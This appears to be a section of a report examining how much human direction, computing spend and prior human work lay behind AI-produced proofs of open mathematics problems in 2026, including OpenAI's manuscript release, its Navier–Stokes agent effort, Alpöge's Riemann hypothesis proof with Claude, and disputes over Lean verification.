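Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the benchmark's limit would have stopped those attempts. More computation was enough to solve them without mathematical advice.

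The search cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The 14 successful attempts account for at most $5,400 of that, so more than 97% of the money went to failed attempts. Good advice on which problems or approaches to drop could have saved much of it, which fits the weak claim about guidance. The experiment doesn't show whether a mathematician would give better advice than a program.

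Developers' figures can leave out this cost. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results by an internal version of Astra. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions took about $2,000 of tokens. That is about $200 per result, similar to the cost of Epoch AI's successful attempts, but the estimate covers only the ten problems the model solved.

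Astra's failures don't show that it couldn't solve the other problems. Epoch AI made 172 attempts at them, mostly between two and five per problem. If Astra had a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, three attempts would all fail 73% of the time.

The Lean requirement also makes the benchmark harder than just finding a proof. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, the argument took 18 pages in ordinary language, but the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long. Most of the extra length came from a known theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

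By October 29, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### One prompt to one agent

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families, each of which can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, so later reports such as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) give the total as 719. The number of families better indicates how many separate advances OpenAI claims, though some are only partial progress on a problem.

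One manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. Under the hypothesis, the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 1/2. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscript contains a claimed proof that there are none with a real part above 7/8. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), another of Mowshowitz's posts, quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that a human who did this would instantly win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The mathematician Steven Strogatz singled out a result on multiplying two n × n matrices, which lowers the growth in the number of operations from about n^2.37 to n^2.25.

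OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9%. This is a rough estimate because a family may bear on several problems or only partly solve one, and OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough.

The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If each of the 4,000 attempts took that long, the search used 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per published family.

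People had little opportunity to steer most of these attempts. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The company didn't publish the prompts, but Mowshowitz quotes an instruction to produce a full solution even if the problem is "open". The instruction may stop a model from giving up early, but it contains no mathematical idea.

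The exceptions included the result on the zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI produced both outside its standard procedure, so the amount of human help behind two of the most prominent results is less clear than for the rest.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, argues that claims about single agents solving problems from single prompts remain unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others replicate the results. Lean can't verify these claims because it checks only whether a proof is valid. A valid proof would pass whether a model wrote it alone or relied on weeks of expert advice.

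### Directing ten thousand agents

OpenAI's staff played a much larger part in the company's best-known result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and a Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without bound in a finite time.

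OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how people directed the search:

1. Staff heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and a few other problems.
2. The official problem has four versions. Staff gave the two that call for a proof of smoothness and the two that call for a breakdown to separate groups of agents.
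3. They also added easier problems. One asked whether flows can break down under the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Nearly 100 agents found such a breakdown in about 50 hours.
4. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes to be the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution.
5. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding system, to collect each group's most useful insights and passed these on to the others.

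The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and had received shared insights in this way. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, at a cost that OpenAI executives put in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

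Some of these decisions count as human feedback in the narrow sense, because the staff were responding to what the agents had produced. Moving from the Euler equations to Navier–Stokes also served as a short curriculum. But the mathematics in the help the staff gave came from the agents. People decided where the search should continue and the system worked out what to do there, as in the robot experiments of Torne and colleagues.

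A program could perhaps make such decisions. AlphaProof already used one to assign problems and a language model to write easier variants. OpenAI doesn't report a run on Navier–Stokes without staff direction, so it is unclear how much the direction contributed. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* contrasts this large effort with the single agents behind October's results. If OpenAI's account of those results is right, many open problems don't need such direction. Navier–Stokes may have been harder than those problems, or the model, which OpenAI was still training, may have improved in the month between.

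The rumour also helped, because it suggested that these problems were within reach. It concerned the work of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, warns that even a rumour can now set off an AI effort that overtakes the original project, which gives mathematicians a reason to stop sharing promising directions (quoted in Willison, 2026). If they did, AI developers would lose one way of learning what is worth trying.

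### A mathematician who chose the approach

On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's model. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

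This case comes closest to the kind of human guidance its defenders have in mind. A mathematician's sense of what to try first directed the search to where the model could make progress. OpenAI's agents had also tried the Riemann hypothesis in September, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The October release contained only the weaker result about zeros above 7/8.

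The comparison is far from controlled. OpenAI took agents off the other prize problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so its September attempt ended early. Alpöge also used a different model, and he doesn't report what Claude would have done with only the problem statement. His choice of approach may have been essential, or it may have saved the computing a longer search would have used.

More modest collaboration is becoming common. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that in August 2026, 25% of new mathematical preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. Only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

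### What people still have to check

Lean verifies that code proves the statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to check that this statement expresses the intended problem and that any accompanying paper contains the same argument.

Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof gave mathematicians confidence in the result. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports Hansen's view that the code reflects a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. By late November, outside checking supported the theorem but had not established that the proof in the paper was the one verified in Lean.

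In October, OpenAI claimed to have settled half of another Millennium Prize problem, the question of whether Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically well founded. At OpenAI's request, five outside physicists checked that the Lean statement matched the problem, and they accepted the result on November 10, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The Lean code has about a million lines and the proof in ordinary language has 1,147 pages, which the physicists "do not claim to fully understand". The human judgement needed here concerned the statement and came after the search had finished.

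Checking is less advanced for the other claims:

- About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release had a Lean proof when Techno-Science reported on them. The three withdrawn manuscripts contained a sign error and had no Lean proof, and OpenAI revised fourteen others. International Business Times reports that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the findings, although Engadget describes the group as having confirmed them.
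- Reports on Alpöge's proof differ. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists had certified it. The newspaper's later article says nobody outside Alpöge's team had reported confirming that the Lean statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Both could be true if the specialists only confirmed that the code runs. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, put his confidence in the proof at 98 or 99%.
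- Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on November 20, in which a fluid breaks down without any external force. Nobody outside their team had reported checking it by late November, and they had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

Many mathematicians want a proof to provide understanding as well as certainty. Maynard said of the Riemann hypothesis that people "really wanted to know why it was true". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author doesn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and argued that work on understanding the hypothesis could now begin.

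The same disagreement followed the October release. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, says AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to nearly that of a top researcher within a year. It also reports that the Association for Human Mathematics issued a statement calling the mass publication a show of power and asking researchers to stop working with OpenAI. Tao shared the statement.

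These objections affect what a system should learn to do. If a system is rewarded for any proof that Lean accepts, it gets no extra reward for an argument that people can follow. Alpöge said that his code "is full of garbage", although it compiles. If mathematicians want explanations, a person or a model trained on people's judgements has to assess how well a proof explains its result.

### Ideas that were already in print

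A model that solves a problem without human help may still depend on human ideas. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August, it said the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that the mathematical physicist Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, says Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. He believes ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. On this view, the model completed a long and difficult search using an approach that a person had already developed.

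The other half of the problem is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten sees no comparable groundwork for it and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". His guess implies that AI systems will do much better where human work has already made the right kind of step likely. A proof of the second half without such groundwork would count against that view.

Combining known ideas in a new way is still discovery, and mathematicians do it often. Models did something similar in the experiments where they learned single operations and then solved problems that required several of them. The examples from August and from Yang–Mills are too few to show how often AI proofs contain an idea with no clear precedent.

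### Help that may have come during training

OpenAI has not disclosed in detail how it trained the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, saying only that training began on August 28 and was continuing when it announced the result. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the advisory group had urged companies to publish the model, prompts and computing behind each result. Even if companies published all of this, readers would learn how a model solved a problem but not how it was trained to do so.

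An agent that solves an open problem from one prompt may or may not have benefited from human feedback during training, such as the expert grades used to train DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier or the step labels used to train OpenAI's 2023 scorer.

Mathematicians who use AI products may contribute to AI results without knowing it. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year using Codex and Claude, and their Codex sessions contained drafts of the project. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and says he got no answer, though he made no accusation.

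OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it "cannot rule out" the possibility. It also points out that the proofs differ significantly. For the Euler equations, the results differ too, since the pair's fluid has an external force acting on it and OpenAI's doesn't. If a company trains on mathematicians' sessions with its models, the models can learn from the mathematicians' corrections and suggestions, which are human feedback in the narrow sense.
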